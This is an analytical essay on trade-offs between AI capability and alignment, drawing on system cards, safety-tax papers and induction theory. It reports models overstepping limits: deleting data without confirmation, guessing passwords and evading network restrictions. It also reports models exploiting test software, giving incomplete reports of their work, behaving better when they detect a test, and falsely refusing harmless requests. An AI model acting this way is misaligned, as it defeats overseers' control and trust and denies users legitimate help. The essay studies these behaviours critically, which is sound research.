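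Suppose an old model attempts something harmful in 100 out of a million tasks, and 1% of its attempts succeed, causing one harmful incident. Its successor makes only 20 attempts in a million tasks, but half of them succeed, causing ten incidents. If each incident is equally serious, the new model does ten times as much harm even though it misbehaves one-fifth as often. To keep the risk unchanged, the developer would have had to reduce the attempts to two.

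Anthropic has described its own models this way. *Section 4a*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the company as calling the model its best-aligned release to date by a significant margin. The company also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates that model's alignment risk as very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

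In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic calls the model its "most aligned model to date" on an automated audit. In the audit, one AI model puts another through about 3,200 simulated sessions, and a third scores the tested model's behaviour on several dozen points. Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model in the comparison. Yet Anthropic describes the overall alignment risk as "very low, but higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview". It reached that verdict partly because it found Opus 5 no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already released.

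Opus 5 was the most aligned overall, but it ignored explicit constraints slightly more often than another recent model, Mythos 5. In one audit session, it received a reminder to get the user's confirmation before deleting data. It treated an earlier request to clean up a batch of jobs as confirmation and deleted all 120. During Anthropic's internal use, an early version was logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic found attempts to get around safety or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and thinks they were aimed at finishing the user's task. That is a low propensity, but even 0.005% of 100 million outputs would be 5,000 attempts.

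When Anthropic's safety filters detect a dangerous request, they can pass it from Opus 5 to the older Opus 4.8. The combined system scores slightly worse on some alignment measures because Opus 4.8 is less aligned, but Anthropic believes it is safer because Opus 4.8 is also less capable of helping someone do harm. The harm here would come mostly from people misusing the model, but a model that misbehaves on its own can also do less harm if it is less capable.

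Capability gains can increase misalignment risk even if they don't make a model less aligned. A good propensity score therefore supports the claim that capability gains don't reduce alignment, but not the claim that they don't increase risk. A developer can also reduce risk without improving alignment, by limiting what the model has access to.

### How far to trust an alignment assessment

Alignment tests show what a model does in constructed situations. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) described how Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. They wanted to know which harmful actions the models would attempt if given the chance. They did not try to estimate how often such chances arise in real life or how often the attempts would succeed. They called the science of alignment evaluation "new and far from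 mature".

They also warned that the absolute scores were meaningless because they depended heavily on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts. Clear differences between models on the same test were more informative, and testing for a trade-off mainly requires such comparisons. But a comparison is fair only if the test works equally well on both models, and evaluation awareness makes that doubtful.

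Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Suppose two models each misbehave in 4% of real situations, but never when they recognise a test. The weaker model recognises 20% of tests, so it misbehaves in 3.2% of them. The more capable model recognises 80%, so it misbehaves in 0.8%. The more capable model appears to misbehave a quarter as often, although the two behave equally badly in real use. If recognising tests becomes easier with capability, this error will make capability gains appear to improve alignment. Tests could also make a model look worse than it is, for instance if it takes a scenario for fiction and plays along.

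The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 to see whether it would sabotage AI safety research. In one test, the institute gave models the record of a sabotage attempt already under way. Opus 5 actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 cases, or 0.1%, compared with 13.6% for Mythos 5. The institute also asked models to tell real usage data from realistic imitations. Opus 5 was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for the older Opus 4.7. During the sabotage tests, Opus 5 rarely mentioned that it might be in a test, but the institute thinks models may be able to notice a test and act on that without saying so. It therefore can't be confident that the good results reflect how the model behaves in real use.

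Anthropic is more confident, and considers it unlikely that evaluation awareness significantly undermined its conclusions about Opus 5. This is partly because it used real software environments and its own code to make many of the tests realistic. Opus 5's output also contained fewer suspicions of being tested than that of other recent models, but Anthropic doesn't know why. It also found cases where the model's internal activity represented a grader that its output didn't mention. Anthropic's confidence seems reasonable for common faults such as overconfident answers, which also turned up in ordinary use. It is harder to justify for rare, deliberate misbehaviour, which a model would have the most reason to avoid during a test.

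Rare misbehaviour is difficult to find even when a model doesn't detect that it is being tested. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 sessions, a random sample of 3,200 sessions will miss it about 97% of the time. Developers try to find more cases by choosing situations likely to elicit misbehaviour, but they can only include situations they have thought of.

Outside critics have questioned whether companies' evidence supports their conclusions. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises the card for being honest about its limits, but argues that some of its verdicts are more confident than the methods justify. The critique mainly objects that some reassuring conclusions rest on a test or comparison that Anthropic's own findings put in doubt. It doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

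A model might also interfere with a test. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on systems that exploited the testing software instead of doing the task. The survey notes that these examples don't show how common the problem is. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 gives separate arguments that the model did well on its alignment assessment and that it was unable to undermine that assessment. The second argument is based partly on the model being not very reliable on complex tasks. This support will weaken as models become more reliable, so a developer may have less reason to trust the same assessment of a later model.

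### What a pair of measures must do

Before using two scores to test a claim about a trade-off, researchers should check that the scores meet these requirements:

- Either score can change without the other. Researchers can check this with a skilled model that they have deliberately trained to misbehave and a weak model that follows instructions as well as it can. The first should score high on capability and low on alignment, and the second the reverse.
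- The alignment score distinguishes a model that declines to do harm from one that tries and fails, and an honest mistake from a deliberate one.
- A second test of the same kind of alignment, with a different format, ranks the models in a similar order.
- Both models take the same tests with the same tools and graders, and there are enough models or repeated runs to rule out a chance result.
- Researchers have estimated how much each model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test, and the effect is smaller than the loss of alignment they are trying to detect.
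- The alignment score measures propensity alone. If the claim is about risk, researchers also need estimates of what the model could achieve by misbehaving and what it would have access to.

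## Looking for a counterexample among existing systems

Researchers have reported many possible counterexamples to the claims that capability gains never reduce alignment and that alignment training never reduces capability. Most come from small models that anyone can download, retrain and test. For each counterexample, we need to know whether the model's tendency to misbehave increased or only its ability to do so, whether the comparison was fair, and whether someone later found a way to avoid the loss.

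Many of these studies measure alignment by how often a model refuses harmful requests, and they call the training that teaches it to refuse "safety training". Refusal is only one part of alignment. A model that complies with a request its developer wants it to refuse isn't doing what the developer intends, but it may be doing exactly what the user intends. A model that refuses reliably might still lie to its users or sabotage their work. A lower refusal rate is therefore a counterexample only for people who count refusing as part of alignment.

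### Early models: a tax on small models but not on large ones

The first measurements came from models trained to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported that InstructGPT had only "minimal performance regressions" on public language tests, after OpenAI had partly repaired a larger loss. Even a minimal loss refutes the claim that alignment never reduces capability if the claim allows no tolerance, but it might not if the claim allows a few points. The repair also shows that much of the original loss was avoidable.

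*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) found that modest interventions to make models helpful, honest and harmless did not reduce the performance of large models. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic then applied RLHF to models of several sizes in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The smaller models got worse on a wide variety of tests. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved when a test gave them only the question, and did as well as before when it also gave them a few worked examples.

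The test with worked examples is probably the fairer comparison, because the examples make it clear even to a model that has only been pretrained that it is supposed to answer. So RLHF may have made the large models' existing knowledge easier to use without adding to it. Even so, RLHF didn't lower the large models' scores on these tests but did lower the small models' scores, which refutes both the claim that alignment always reduces capability and the claim that it never does.

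These results don't show how much harmlessness training alone reduced the models' capabilities, because Bai and colleagues also trained them to be helpful at the same time, and found a tension between the two aims. As with GPT-4, a gain from learning to be helpful could hide a loss from learning to refuse. Having 13 billion parameters or more also doesn't guarantee that a model avoids the tax, since researchers later measured a severe one in a model with 32 billion.

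### Safety training made reasoning models worse at reasoning

That model was a reasoning model, which writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of training a model to reason and then training it for safety. They used s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training an ordinary chat model, Qwen-32B-Instruct, on worked solutions to difficult problems.

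Huang and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-32B by training the finished model further on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses, going through the set five times. In one experiment, the responses came from the DirectRefusal dataset and gave a short, fixed line of thought followed by a refusal. In another, they came from the SafeChain dataset and contained long reasoning. The researchers then tested each model on mathematics and science, and on 1,000 harmful questions it had not seen in training.

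| Model | Average reasoning score | Harmful questions that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct, the original chat model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after safety training on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after safety training on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal eliminated nearly all the harmful answers, but it lowered the reasoning score by 31 points and left the model worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. SafeChain lowered the score by only 7 points and removed about half of the harmful answers. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models made from the same chat model, and their scores on science questions fell by 1 to 15 points. In one of them, SafeChain lowered the score by 8 points and didn't reduce harmful answers at all.

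Huang and colleagues ran the same tests on each model before and after safety training, so the baseline is fair. With any reasonable tolerance, the results refute the claim that alignment training never costs capability. Huang and colleagues go further and conclude that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off", at least when developers train in these two stages. Their evidence doesn't support this, because they tried only one training method with two datasets, and the choice of dataset alone made a difference of 24 points in s1.1-32B. SafeChain, the paper that introduced one of the datasets, had reported that training on it improved reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues could not confirm this.

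*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) also turns an observation about past experiments into a universal claim about safety training. It defines the safety tax as the phenomenon that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance. But its evidence is only that several methods had reduced the loss without fully removing it, leaving a slight one.

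### How much of the loss can developers avoid?

In 2026, several teams published methods for reducing the loss. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the loss came from the safety examples. Developers usually take these from people or other models, so a model that learns from them also has to imitate an unfamiliar way of thinking. The researchers had the model rewrite each example in its own words, kept the original wherever the rewrite rambled or commented on the instructions, and then trained the model as before.

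Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, did without fixed examples. Their method has the following steps:

1. The model answers a request, which may be harmful or harmless.
2. A frozen copy of the same model reads the request and the answer, along with an extra instruction. For harmful requests this instruction encourages refusal, and for harmless ones it encourages a helpful answer.
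3. At each word of the answer, the copy estimates how likely every possible next word is.
4. Training moves the model's own estimates closer to the copy's.

The model and its copy differ mostly in the first ten or so words, where an answer starts either with something like "Sure" or with a refusal. Training therefore changes those words a lot and the later reasoning much less. The researchers tried 30 instructions for harmful requests and kept the one that most often turned an unsafe answer into a safe one.

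Two other methods adjust the training steps themselves. Imagine a model's settings as a position on a map, where moving east improves its reasoning. A training step that would improve safety moves the model three units west and four units north. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes the westward part, so the model moves only four units north. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes both eastward and westward movement, even when moving east would have improved reasoning. Both methods protect reasoning only approximately, because the direction that counts as east changes as the model moves. They also protect only the abilities that the researchers sampled to find that direction.

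The table compares some of the results with those of the same models before safety training. The scores come from different tests, so only scores in the same row can be compared.

| New method | Model and measure | Before safety training | After a comparison method | After the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the examples (DirectRefusal) | s1.1-7B, four reasoning tests | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 |
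| Rewriting the examples (R1-ACT, another safety dataset) | s1.1-7B, four reasoning tests | 57.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 |
| Learning from a frozen copy | Qwen3-0.6B, five reasoning tests | 51.7 | 44.3 | 48.0 |
| Learning from a frozen copy | Qwen3-8B, five reasoning tests | 84.0 | 83.3 | 86.6 |
| SAVeR² | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, five general tests | 65.5 | 61.8 | 64.8 |
| Removing movement in both directions | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, following instructions | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |

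Every method in the table did better than the one its developers compared it with, but this doesn't mean that the tax is gone. Xie and colleagues cut the loss with DirectRefusal from 39 points to 9, and with two other datasets, losses of 14 and 15 points remained. A reader who sees only the 30-point improvement could easily miss that the model still scores well below where it started.

The results of Fu and colleagues also depend on the baseline. Across five models, the average reasoning score was 3 points higher than with an earlier safety method. Compared with the same models before any safety training, the average score fell in three models and rose in two. In the two that improved, scores in mathematics and science fell by up to 4 points, but larger gains in programming made up for this. Measuring the tax separately for each capability, as Leike does, is useful here because these two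 models have a positive tax on mathematics and a negative one on programming.

Sun, Liu and colleagues come closest to showing that safety training can be free. They define the tax as:

Tax = max(0, reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after)

A model that improves has a tax of zero. On the general tests, the average score rose slightly for the models with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters and fell by 0.7 points for the one with 7 billion. A loss this small could easily be chance, because one of the five tests is a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, and solving one fewer lowers the average by about 0.7 points. When the method was applied to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 86.6 to 85.3. With a tolerance of two points, none of these models lost general ability, which counts against the claim that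 alignment training always reduces capability.

But the averages leave out another drawback, the increase in false refusals. In tests by Sun, Liu and colleagues, the model refused 4.7% of harmless requests before safety training and 22.3% afterward. It would have refused 47.7% if they hadn't added harmless requests to the training. False refusals also increased in all five models that Fu and colleagues tested. On one set of harmless requests, one model's refusal rate rose from 0% to 21% after training.

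A false refusal is closer to a loss of alignment than a loss of capability, since the model could have done the task and neither the user nor the developer wanted it to refuse. Some of what these papers describe as a trade-off between safety and capability is therefore a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and helping with everything else, and developers want an aligned model to do both.

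The gains in safety may also be smaller than they look. After Fu and colleagues trained it, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to about 2% of ordinary harmful requests. But when they tried a collection of human-written tricks for getting around refusals, at least one trick still worked for 62% of 159 harmful tasks, down from all of them before training. Closing the remaining gap might take more safety training, and nobody knows how that would affect the model's capabilities.

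For Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, Sun, Zhang and colleagues report that their method raised safety training's "average gain" from 20% to 33%. This figure combines safety and capability scores, so it can be positive even when capability falls, and they advise readers to look at the individual tests. The model still scored about 10 points lower on instruction following than before safety training. Training with the method took almost three hours, compared with under two for ordinary safety training, although mixing in general data took over four.

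These methods show that much of the loss of general ability in *Safety Tax* and similar experiments was avoidable. They don't prove that developers can always avoid all of it, and the model that lost the least also refused far more harmless requests. The original 31-point loss came from a crude method, so it doesn't show how much ability a model must lose to become safe.

### A small loss from alignment data in pretraining

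Developers can also try to improve alignment before post-training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, suspected that models learn how an AI is supposed to behave partly from what people write about AI. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the writing about AI in the training data. For some models, about 1% of the text consisted of synthetic documents in which AI systems faced difficult situations and made the aligned choice.

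The researchers tested the models with 4,174 questions that each offered two actions. In one question, the model chooses between building a successor loyal to its developers' goals and building one secretly loyal to the model's own. On one set of questions, the model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time without the extra documents and 9% with them. On questions that the documents had not been written to cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates on the first set were 34% without the documents and 9% with them.

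These questions come closer than refusal tests to measuring what a model tries to do, although a model may not act on the answer it chooses. The loss in capability was small, with the average score on seven tests falling from 49% to between 45% and 47%, depending on when the documents were added. Models that received the documents late did slightly better on school mathematics and about 6 points worse on a broad knowledge test.

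Tice and colleagues call this a minimal "safety tax", but the difference in scores might have another cause. Each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours on high-end chips, so they couldn't repeat the runs to see how much the scores vary by chance. The order of the training data also differed between some of the models. If we allow a drop of up to five points, the results are consistent with the claim that alignment doesn't reduce capability. If we allow only one point, they look like a counterexample, but confirming it would take repeated runs.

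Developers could also apply this method to an existing model without the expense of retraining it from scratch. When the researchers added the extra documents only in the last 1% of training before post-training, the finished model chose the misaligned action 15% of the time, compared with 13% when they added them throughout.

### Does reasoning training make models less aligned?

The experiment by Huang and colleagues also provides evidence in the other direction, because a capability gain seems to have made the model less aligned. Before they did any safety training, reasoning training had raised the model's average score from 41% to 63%, but it had also raised the share of harmful questions that got a harmful answer from 17% to 60%.

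Part of the increase could reflect greater ability rather than greater willingness, because a harmful answer requires both. When the researchers asked for "the f word" in Spanish, s1.1-32B reasoned at length and found it. After safety training on SafeChain, the model still tried to answer but got the word wrong. But greater ability probably explains only a small part of the increase, because the original chat model could presumably have answered many of the questions it refused, and most of them don't require graduate-level science. The test also defines harm broadly, since many people would consider a vulgar word in Spanish harmless.

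The comparison is less fair than it looks, because the original chat model had learned to refuse harmful requests, and in the two-stage procedure nobody tries to preserve those refusals until after the reasoning training has taught s1.1-32B to solve problems. If refusing harmful requests counts as alignment, the result refutes the broad claim that capability gains never reduce alignment, but not the narrower claim that they never do so when developers try to keep their models aligned while pursuing those gains.

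To test that narrower claim, we should compare the original chat model with the final one, after both reasoning training and safety training. In *Safety Tax*, neither safety dataset produced a final model that beat the original on both capability and safety. With SafeChain, the final model was more capable than the original but more likely to give harmful answers, while with DirectRefusal it was safer but less capable.

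The smaller model did better with rewritten examples. Xie and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the chat model that s1.1-7B appears to come from. After reasoning training and safety training on the rewritten DirectRefusal examples, the average reasoning score rose from the chat model's 40.2 to 48.7, and the average safety score rose from 82.8 to 96.3. Judged by these averages, the result is a counterexample to the claim that capability gains always reduce alignment.

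The average hides a large drop on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 14 fields. That score fell from 57.4 to 20.1, while the other three reasoning scores rose. Most of the fall happened during reasoning training, before any safety training. The researchers limited each response to 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text), which may have lowered the score by cutting off some long chains of reasoning. The final model is more capable if the standard is a higher average, but not if it is a higher score on every test.

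Other reasoning models are among the hardest to push into harmful behaviour. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares 32 models with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters. The three safest were all reasoning models: GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking. The paper attributes their safety to their ability to reason and reflect. That may be right, but the models come from developers with different training methods, so the comparison can't show that reasoning made them safer. Still, these three are evidence that a model can have both strong reasoning and comparatively strong refusals.

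The paper also warns that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's output, may weaken safety. Several of the models in the experiments above are distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. Their high rates of harmful answers may therefore be due more to how developers trained them to reason than to reasoning itself.

### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow task can make it misaligned in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models they had fine-tuned only to write insecure code gave badly misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. Tice and colleagues note that later work has also found emergent misalignment in realistic post-training. The extra pretraining documents did not protect their own models from it.

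Emergent misalignment is a weak counterexample to the no-trade-off claim. That claim is about improvements in capability, and a model that learns to write insecure code hasn't obviously become more capable. The result matters mainly because it shows that training can change behaviour far outside the subject of the training data, so a developer who trains a model only on programming can't assume that nothing else will change.

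An experiment on simple arithmetic comes closer to a counterexample. Researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In some training examples, the user asked for the answer. In others, the user suggested an answer and asked the model to confirm it. The suggested answer was always correct, so none of the examples called for the model to disagree.

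The training made the model better at mathematics, including a related operation that was not in the examples. It also made the model more sycophantic. The model more often confirmed users' false statements on other mathematical questions and, to a lesser extent, on capital cities and medicine. The researchers counted only cases where the model answered correctly when asked plainly, so the increase reflects a greater tendency to agree with users, not a lack of knowledge.

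Here capability rose while alignment fell, and the test distinguished the two. This refutes the claim that capability gains never reduce alignment, although the model is tiny and the results varied a lot between runs. But the loss looks avoidable, because a developer who noticed the obvious defect in the data could add examples in which the user is wrong.

The researchers wanted to know what a developer who had not noticed the defect could do. They gave themselves only a small set of examples in which the model corrected users about capital cities, and compared seven ways of using them. When they simply mixed the examples into the training data, the model learned to correct people about capitals but remained too agreeable elsewhere. Giving the examples more weight reduced this problem but made the model worse at mathematics.

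A penalty for drifting away from the original model worked better. During training, the developer measures how differently the new and original models respond to the alignment examples, and penalises the difference. This beat more complicated methods, but some trade-off remained with every method tried. The researchers needed examples about greatest common divisors to prevent sycophancy on that topic.

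They found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice while trying to keep it well behaved on other subjects. The experiment is useful for comparing methods, but it doesn't test whether capability gains reduce alignment, because the task was itself a form of misbehaviour.

In a newer technique, the developer trains a small removable add-on to have the unwanted trait, attaches it to the model during the main training, and discards it afterward. Because the add-on already supplies the trait, training puts less pressure on the model to learn it. The technique's inventors report a better balance between keeping the wanted skill and suppressing the unwanted trait than they got from penalties or special prompts.

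These experiments support a distinction between whether a loss can be avoided and whether a developer will find out how in time, which the claim "never has to cost" leaves out. The way to avoid the loss may be simple, as it probably was in the arithmetic experiment, but a developer who doesn't know which bad habit the training will produce may still miss it.

### Deployed models

Commercial models are much more capable than any of the small models in these experiments, but their records are harder to interpret because outsiders rarely learn which of a developer's many changes caused a problem. They can test whether each new model is at least as aligned as the last without knowing the cause, but the cause matters a great deal in judging whether the developer could have avoided a loss of alignment.

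Leike recalls early reasoning models that lied or cheated on programming tests. They are good candidates for a capability gain that made alignment worse, because cheating on a test is evidence of a model's tendency to cheat as well as its ability. Later models have a better record, which suggests that developers could have avoided at least some of this behaviour, but not necessarily with the methods they had at the time.

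Claude Opus 5 is a less clear case because it is reluctant to admit ignorance on factual questions. A model that attempts more questions will usually get more of them right and more of them wrong. If Anthropic wants its models to say when they don't know something, this reluctance is a small loss of alignment in one area. Opus 5 did well on Anthropic's broader audit, so whether it is a counterexample depends on whether "no less aligned" refers to an overall score or to every kind of behaviour.

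The incomplete reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models gave of their own work are harder to excuse on those grounds. The models knew about the obstacles they left out, so the omissions suggest a change in the models' tendencies rather than a gap in their knowledge. OpenAI also compared them with their direct predecessor, which is a fair baseline for a claim about successive models. GPT-6.2 Astra is a counterexample to the claim that capability gains never reduce alignment if it is more capable than GPT-6 Astra and honest reporting counts as part of alignment. That would still leave open whether capability gains ever have to reduce alignment.

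## What a run of favourable results supports

Many of the possible counterexamples among existing models are disputed, and developers have found ways to reduce some of the losses. Someone who believes that capability gains never reduce alignment might therefore point to a list of successes. Suppose the list contains 20 successive capability increases, and careful tests found no loss of alignment in any of them. Suppose also that the cases are alike and independent, as if drawn at random from all the increases that developers will ever make. Real model releases don't meet these conditions, but starting with the ideal case makes it easier to see what the record supports.

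### Hume's problem and Popper's asymmetry

In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what justifies any step from cases we have observed to cases we haven't. Henderson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Problem of Induction*, illustrates the problem using Hume's example of bread. Bread has nourished us so far, so we expect the next piece to nourish us too. This expectation assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Hume argued that we can't prove this assumption by reasoning alone, because we can imagine without contradiction that the next piece will poison us. We can't support it with experience either, because every argument from experience already relies on it.

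Hume thought that habit leads people to make such inferences. His argument applies equally to a forecast about a developer's next model and to a claim about all later models, so it gives us no reason to trust one more than the other. To compare them, we have to assume that past cases are evidence about future ones and then work out how strong that evidence is.

The philosopher Karl Popper emphasised an asymmetry between refuting a universal claim and proving it. One capability increase that reduces alignment refutes the claim that capability increases never do so, but no finite number of harmless increases proves it, because the next one could be the exception. Popper concluded that scientists should try to refute their theories, and that passing a test counts in a theory's favour only if the theory could easily have failed it. By this standard, 20 models that behave well on everyday requests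 provide little support for the claim. They would provide more if the tests had targeted the misbehaviour that the new training was most likely to cause.

A refutation is also only as reliable as its counterexample. Popper required an effect that others could reproduce, since a single odd result might be a mistake. Tice and colleagues found a small loss of capability, but the runs have not been repeated, so it is not yet a firm counterexample.

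### How common could losses be after 20 successes?

Twenty successes do limit how often losses can plausibly occur. If 14% of capability increases reduced alignment, each increase would have an 86% chance of being harmless, and the chance of 20 harmless increases in a row would be only about 5%. If losses were more common than that, the record would be even more surprising. Statisticians call this figure the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

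1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139, or about 14%

A shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of cases, which here gives 15%. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and it becomes more accurate as the number of cases grows.

A record of 20 harmless increases in a row is therefore compatible with a loss in about one of every seven increases. To lower the bound to 1%, a developer would need a run of about 300, which would take 75 years at four increases per year.

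The calculation also assumes that the tests catch every loss. If they catch only half, the record limits the rate of *detected* losses to 14%, and the true rate could be as high as 28%.

### Laplace's rule and the zero for an unlimited future

The upper bound doesn't tell us how likely the next increase is to be harmless. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to calculate this. Let *p* be the share of all capability increases that are harmless. Before seeing any results, we treat every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability that the first *n* increases are all harmless is then the average of *pⁿ* over all these values, which is 1/(*n* + 1). If the first *n* were harmless, the probability that the next *m* will be too is:

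[1/(*n* + *m* + 1)] ÷ [1/(*n* + 1)] = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

After 20 harmless capability increases, the probability that the next one is harmless is 21/22, or about 95%. The probability that the next 20 are all harmless is 21/41, or 51%, and for the next 100, it is 21/121, or 17%. This probability approaches zero as the number of future increases grows without limit. The same record can therefore make us confident that the next increase will be harmless, unsure whether the next 20 all will be, and certain that one will eventually reduce alignment.

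The zero comes from the starting assumption. If the number of capability increases is unlimited, the claim that none of them reduces alignment requires *p* to be exactly 1. With *p* at 0.9999, a long run of successes is likely, but a loss will still occur sooner or later. When we spread our belief evenly over all possible values of *p*, each single value, including 1, gets a probability of zero, and no number of successes can raise a probability that starts at zero.

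Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who tried to build a logic of inductive reasoning, met the same result in the middle of the twentieth century. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* explains, he based this logic on a logical interpretation of probability. He wanted to calculate how strongly a body of evidence supports a hypothesis. He developed a family of rules in which, after *s* successes in *n* cases, the next case is a success with probability:

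(*s* + λ/*k*)/(*n* + λ)

Here *k* is the number of possible outcomes, two in our example, and λ determines how slowly the evidence overrides the starting assumption. Setting λ to 2 gives Laplace's rule. For any positive, finite λ, the chance of a loss in the next case falls with each success, but only in rough proportion to 1/*n*. The sum of these chances grows without limit, as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … does, so a loss becomes practically certain if we wait long enough.

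Carnap didn't think this made his logic useless. An engineer who relies on a law of physics to build a bridge needs it to hold for that bridge, not everywhere in the universe. A developer deciding whether to train one more model is in a similar position. But Carnap's reply doesn't help someone who claims that no future capability increase will reduce alignment.

### Giving the universal claim a chance

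Around 1920, the mathematicians Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys offered a different reply. They argued that scientists do become confident in general laws after enough evidence, so a theory of probability that makes this impossible must start from a wrong assumption. They proposed giving the law itself some probability at the start. This is possible even for an endless list of competing laws, as long as the probabilities shrink fast enough. For example, the simplest law could get 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on, which adds up to 1.

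Suppose we start out 10% confident that no capability increase reduces alignment, and spread the other 90% evenly over all values of *p*, as Laplace did. If the universal claim is true, 20 successes are certain. If it is false, their probability is 1/21. After 20 successes, the probability of the universal claim is therefore:

0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 1/21) = 0.70

The record has raised our confidence from 10% to 70%, but the result depends heavily on where we start.

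| Confidence in the universal claim before the results | Confidence after 20 successes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 17.5% |
| 10% | 70% |
| 50% | 95.5% |

A sceptic who initially gives the claim a 1% chance of being true and an optimist who gives it 50% can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether it is probably true. To settle this, they would have to look at the reasons for their starting points, such as theoretical arguments about whether capability gains should affect alignment.

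The result also depends on how often we expect losses if the claim is false, because 20 successes are much stronger evidence against frequent losses than against rare ones. By spreading the 90% evenly, we treated it as quite likely that at least half of all increases would reduce alignment, and 20 successes make that very hard to believe. If we had instead expected losses in exactly 5% of increases, the chance of 20 successes would be 36% even if the universal claim were false, and the record would raise our confidence in the claim only from 10% to 24%. If we had expected losses in 1% of increases, our confidence would rise only to 12%.

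### What software engineers learned about testing

Engineers have faced the same problem with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for a single failure is about 1.1 million years with one copy on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Even then, one failure is too few for a good estimate.

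Engineers normally fix a program when it fails and then continue testing, so they might hope to reach the target faster by extrapolating from its improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over a series of repairs. If the trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

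Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so engineers remove them early. The remaining bugs are harder to find, and fixing each one helps less. In one command-and-control system, the average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units as testing continued. This less than fourfold improvement took almost 12 times as much total testing.

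They also derived a version of Laplace's result for running time. If we know nothing about a program beforehand and it runs for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000 hours. To have an even chance of running for another billion hours, it would need to have already run for a billion hours without failing. These even chances are close to our 51% chance that 20 successes will be followed by 20 more.

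The closest comparison to successive AI models is Littlewood and Strigini's calculation for a development method that has always produced good software. If the method has succeeded *n* times and we started with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is Laplace's rule. They thought even this was probably too optimistic, because a new project can differ from the old ones in important ways and engineers had no convincing measure of how similar two projects are.

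AI developers may not need a one-in-a-billion failure rate to reasonably say that a new model is as aligned as the old one. But the universal claim is stricter than any such engineering requirement, because it allows no losses in alignment.

### Combining tests with other evidence

Testing alone is not enough, so engineers also use evidence about how a program was built. Littlewood and Strigini found that this evidence helps, but not dramatically. If a good development record supports only moderate confidence and feasible testing adds only a little more, the two together still fall far short of the most demanding requirements.

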